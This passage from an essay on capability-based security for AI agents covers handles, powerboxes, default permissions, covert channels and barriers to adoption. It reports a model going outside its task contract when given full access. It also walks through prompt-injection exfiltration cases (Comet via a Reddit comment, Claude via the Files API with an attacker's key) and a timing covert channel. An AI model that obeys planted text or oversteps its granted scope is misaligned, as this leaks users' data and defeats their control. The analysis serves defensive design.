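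PORTICO's handles avoid most of this interpretation because the agent refers to a granted file by its handle instead of its path. The file's name may stay in the conversation after the handle expires, but it is only text, and the agent can't use it without a new grant. The harness therefore doesn't have to remove it.

*LACUNA* achieves something similar through programming-language rules. A model writes code to fill a "hole" in a program, and the code can use a capability only if the surrounding program makes it available at that point. The harness then doesn't have to interpret a string and look for a matching grant, at least for resources the program has already turned into objects.

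Neither method prevents a model from choosing the wrong item among those it holds. If Dana's agent has handles for two suppliers' invoices, planted text in one invoice may still persuade it to alter the other. Using handles also requires turning the first name into a reference, which PORTICO's contracts do with lists of paths that a person wrote in advance.

### Granting by choosing

Capability designers had built working alternatives to permission prompts by the early 2000s. One was CapDesk, a desktop that the company Combex wrote in Miller's language E. A newly installed program had no access to the user's files. When the user picked a document in the file dialog, called a powerbox, the desktop opened it and gave the program access to that document alone. The user saw nothing unusual, because they already had to choose a file to open.

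Few people would replace all their programs to get this protection, so Stiegler, Karp, Miller and others built Polaris at Hewlett-Packard in the mid-2000s to work with ordinary Windows XP programs. Polaris ran each protected program in its own restricted account. When the user double-clicked a document, Polaris copied it to a place the restricted program could reach and copied any changes back to the original. A virus in a Word document could damage that document, but it couldn't search the rest of the user's files. Neither system became a mainstream product, but Polaris showed that a powerbox can work with software that wasn't designed for one.

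The nearest thing in today's AI products is the attachment button. A user who attaches a file to a conversation identifies the file and grants access to it in a single action. When a user connects a whole mailbox or cloud drive, they choose the account once, and the agent later chooses which messages or files to use. Products then use approval prompts to try to return that choice to the user.

Dana can have an agent answer Cal, the supplier, in two ways. With an approval prompt, the agent writes a message, selects a recipient, and asks Dana whether to send it. Dana has to notice if anything is wrong. With a powerbox, Dana clicks on Cal's message and chooses "draft and send a reply". This gives the agent the ability to answer that one message, and Dana has only made a decision that the job required anyway. Planted text can still affect the reply's contents but can't change its recipient.

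Approval prompts can tire users, as Odersky and colleagues and others have warned, and they can also cover the wrong action. Suppose a coding agent must ask before it installs a software package. A hijacked agent can instead add a line to the code that uses a malicious package. When the program fails to run, the developer may install the missing package without suspecting anything. The agent therefore had some authority to install software through the developer, even though it never had permission to do so.

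In some recent systems, a user's request grants some of the authority that a powerbox would grant through a dialog. If Dana writes "pay 400 euros to account 1234", AgentCap treats the account number as trusted because it comes from the request. Writing the number both names the recipient and authorizes the payment. CapScope goes further and has a model work out from the request which files and commands the job will need. This spares the user a series of dialogs, but the model now interprets the user's choice and can leave out something the job needs.

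A powerbox can't present a choice before anyone knows the choice is needed. In Progent's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out whatever tasks are in Alice's email. The user can pick the email but may not know that the task is to summarize other recent emails and send the summary to the user's own Slack account. The agent could then ask the user to select which emails to share and which Slack account should receive the summary. This is better than a yes-or-no prompt if the choices come from the user's own accounts, though it still interrupts someone who wanted to delegate the whole job.

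### What an agent starts with

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a program should have no access until someone grants it. Personal agents have mostly done the opposite. In early 2026 the documentation for OpenClaw, an assistant that people control through chat applications, described full access as the default. In the user's main conversation, its tools ran directly on the user's computer, and the sandbox was off unless the user switched it on.

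OpenClaw's popularity partly explains the choice. People wanted an assistant that could manage their files, calendar and messages without a long setup, and one with broad access impresses new users. But broad access also makes the agent's ordinary reading dangerous, because a message it only has to summarise enters the same context from which it can run commands.

Agentic browsers, in which a model reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf, get their powers from the user's login cookies. In August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated the danger by hiding an instruction to Perplexity's browser, Comet, in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted both in a reply to the comment. Perplexity issued fixes after Brave reported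 the problem.

Summarizing a page requires only that page's text, but the agent could use every account the browser was logged in to. Browsers have long prevented code on one website from reading another's data. That rule didn't help here because the agent was acting as the user, who is allowed to visit both sites.

OpenAI limited the agent in its Atlas browser, launched in October 2025. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files or use other applications on the computer, and the user could start it logged out of websites. The logged-out mode comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's default. But the user has to choose it, and much of the appeal of such a browser is that it can already reach the user's accounts.

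Coding agents have stronger limits than the first personal assistants did. Bouras and colleagues describe products that use sandboxes, approval modes and lists of permitted or forbidden commands. Odersky and colleagues note that agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot still often receive a whole project folder, which may contain passwords and API keys. Even CapScope lets its agents read the whole repository by default, and the harness adds that permission to any sub-agent request that omits it.

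A model with broad access can exceed its task's contract even in ordinary-looking work. Santos-Grueiro ran three coding tasks with GPT-5.5. With full access, the model completed all three but went outside the contract in two. Under PORTICO, it completed all three and stayed within the contract. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the contract even with full access. Three tasks are too few to compare the models, but they illustrate why a good record with one model doesn't justify the same defaults for another.

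Hiding powers that a model can't use has a less certain effect. Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that enforced the same rules but let the model propose a wider range of actions. Neither version carried out a forbidden action. In one set of 20 runs, the wider version blocked 84 attempts and PORTICO blocked 67. In eight other runs, the wider version blocked 39 and PORTICO blocked 48. These results don't show that a narrow start reliably makes the model better behaved, so the case for it rests on limiting what the agent can do.

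Shi and colleagues gave Progent one shared policy for several agents because all the agents worked for the same user. This follows an older assumption that a program should have its user's authority by default. By that reasoning, a Solitaire game could have access to the user's email, since it works for the user too. Under least authority, an agent that books travel could not make bank transfers.

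### Leaks through permitted channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a program that works on a customer's confidential data and may secretly serve someone else. Even if the program can't write files or send messages, it could leak the data by encoding it in the bill for its services, or by making the computer busy and idle in a pattern that another program measures. Lampson called channels of the second kind "covert" because nobody intended them to carry information.

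The designers of recent agent systems mostly put this problem outside their guarantees.

| System | What its designers exclude |
|---|---|
| PORTICO | Covert channels |
| TACIT | Information revealed by how long a program runs or whether it finishes |
| CapSeal | Side channels below the level of the requests that its broker handles |
| CapScope | Secrecy in general, since an agent may read a file and then write its contents elsewhere |
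| Progent | Attacks that change only the agent's text and cause no dangerous tool call |

These exclusions are reasonable for a first version, because an attacker rarely needs a covert channel when an ordinary one is open. Odersky and colleagues cite an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who got Claude to send out a user's data through Anthropic's Files API. Claude's sandbox restricted which internet addresses its code could contact, but Anthropic's servers were on the permitted list. Planted text supplied an API key for the attacker's account, and the code uploaded the data there.

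The permitted list specified a destination but not an account there. A grant to upload files only to Dana's own account would have stopped the attack, because the request could not have used the attacker's key. CapSeal's broker works roughly this way, since it adds the user's key itself.

Sandboxes leave another ordinary channel open, which Odersky and colleagues illustrate with confidential contracts. The agent is allowed to read the contracts and to call the cloud model it runs on. Both actions are legitimate and stay within the sandbox, but together they send the contracts to the model's provider. A user who trusts the provider may not mind, but a law firm might have promised its client not to share them.

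Covert channels matter more as systems block the overt ones. TACIT is the clearest case because its threat model allows for the cloud model helping the attacker. Such a model could write a pure function that runs quickly if one bit of a secret is 0 and slowly if it is 1. Each delay reveals only one bit, but if the program can repeat this and measure each delay accurately, 256 delays would reveal a 256-bit key. An unattended agent can run long enough to do that.

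Lampson considered a program that was trying to leak, whereas many designers of agent systems have assumed a well-meaning model misled by a stranger. Such a model may be clumsy at building a covert channel, but the planted text can include ready-made code, as some of the instructions in TACIT's tests did. Designers could give classified computations a fixed amount of time, or release their results only after a fixed delay. Either would reduce the leak but slow the system, and neither would help with programs that run outside the checked language.

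### Why adoption is slow

The most common obstacle is that existing services grant access by account rather than by capability. A mail server, for example, identifies the caller and then applies that person's rights. Jin and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with remote logins. CapSeal doesn't permit the SSH sockets that many developers rely on, so those developers have to change how they work.

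Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao observe that MCP's November 2025 authorization rules standardise access to a server but don't cover the purpose of each call, the origin of its arguments, or combinations of powers that an agent should never hold together. Anyone who wants those checks has to add a layer, which may not be able to control every call. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers without changes to the agent, but it then can't control tools built into the agent. CapScope needs a harness that can stop a call before it runs, so it can't work with frameworks that only let other software observe calls.

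Polaris suggests that old services are more an inconvenience than a barrier. It used restricted accounts in Windows' own identity system to limit each program. A broker can do much the same for an agent by holding the user's login and offering narrower operations. But somebody has to write and maintain those operations for every service, and the service's logs may show only the user's name.

A second obstacle is that nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need. Santos-Grueiro sorted 80 unsuccessful PORTICO runs by cause:

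| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| PORTICO blocked harmless reads or writes in tasks that contained hostile text | 30 |
| The extra grant was too narrow | 20 |
| The agent had no way to request what it needed, such as permission to create a helper file | 15 |
| The model behaved inconsistently, and some reruns succeeded | 15 |

Restrictions account for 65 of the 80. Someone had written a contract for the task before each of these runs, so a general assistant that often receives new kinds of requests would probably do worse.

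Some evidence suggests that people wouldn't have to write each contract from scratch. Eight templates covered all 70 of Santos-Grueiro's test episodes and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures that had been set aside as a check. However, the templates and the episodes came from the same project. An office that handles similar requests every day might need only a similarly small set of its own, but this result doesn't show how many templates a household would need.

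The main drawbacks of strict grants are the extra work for the agent and the tasks it fails to finish. The checks themselves are fast. AgentCap issues a token in about 67 microseconds and verifies a chain of three delegations in about 151. PORTICO adds a model step each time it creates a new grant, because the model has to receive the handle before it can use it. Some of CapScope's extra time went on model steps after refusals, though Bouras and colleagues didn't measure each cause separately. Faster checks would therefore save little time, but a model that responded sensibly to refusals might save more.

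Skills are also scarce. Odersky and colleagues call Scala 3 the only production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types, and few programmers know that feature. Amazon offers an easier route in its Bedrock AgentCore service, where a company can write rules in Cedar to control which tool calls are allowed. Odersky and colleagues consider such rules little better than access lists, since they can't require that a calculation have no outside effects. Companies that already manage permissions with access lists may still choose Cedar rules because they are familiar.

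Large organisations have accepted stricter programming rules before. Odersky and colleagues point to Google's "safe coding" practice, in which a small group of specialists writes libraries that make certain security mistakes impossible, and everyone else uses the libraries. Capability tools for agents could spread the same way, through a platform that most developers never look inside. With Cloudflare's bindings, a developer who uses Code Mode already gets a restricted sandbox without studying object capabilities.

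The biggest obstacle to adoption may be that developers don't see the benefit until an attack. Santos-Grueiro ran 14 tasks on real software projects, such as the web framework Flask, under six setups that ranged from full access to PORTICO. Agents completed every task under all six, and none did anything its contract forbade. A developer who compared the setups on those tasks alone would have noticed only PORTICO's extra step for each new grant.
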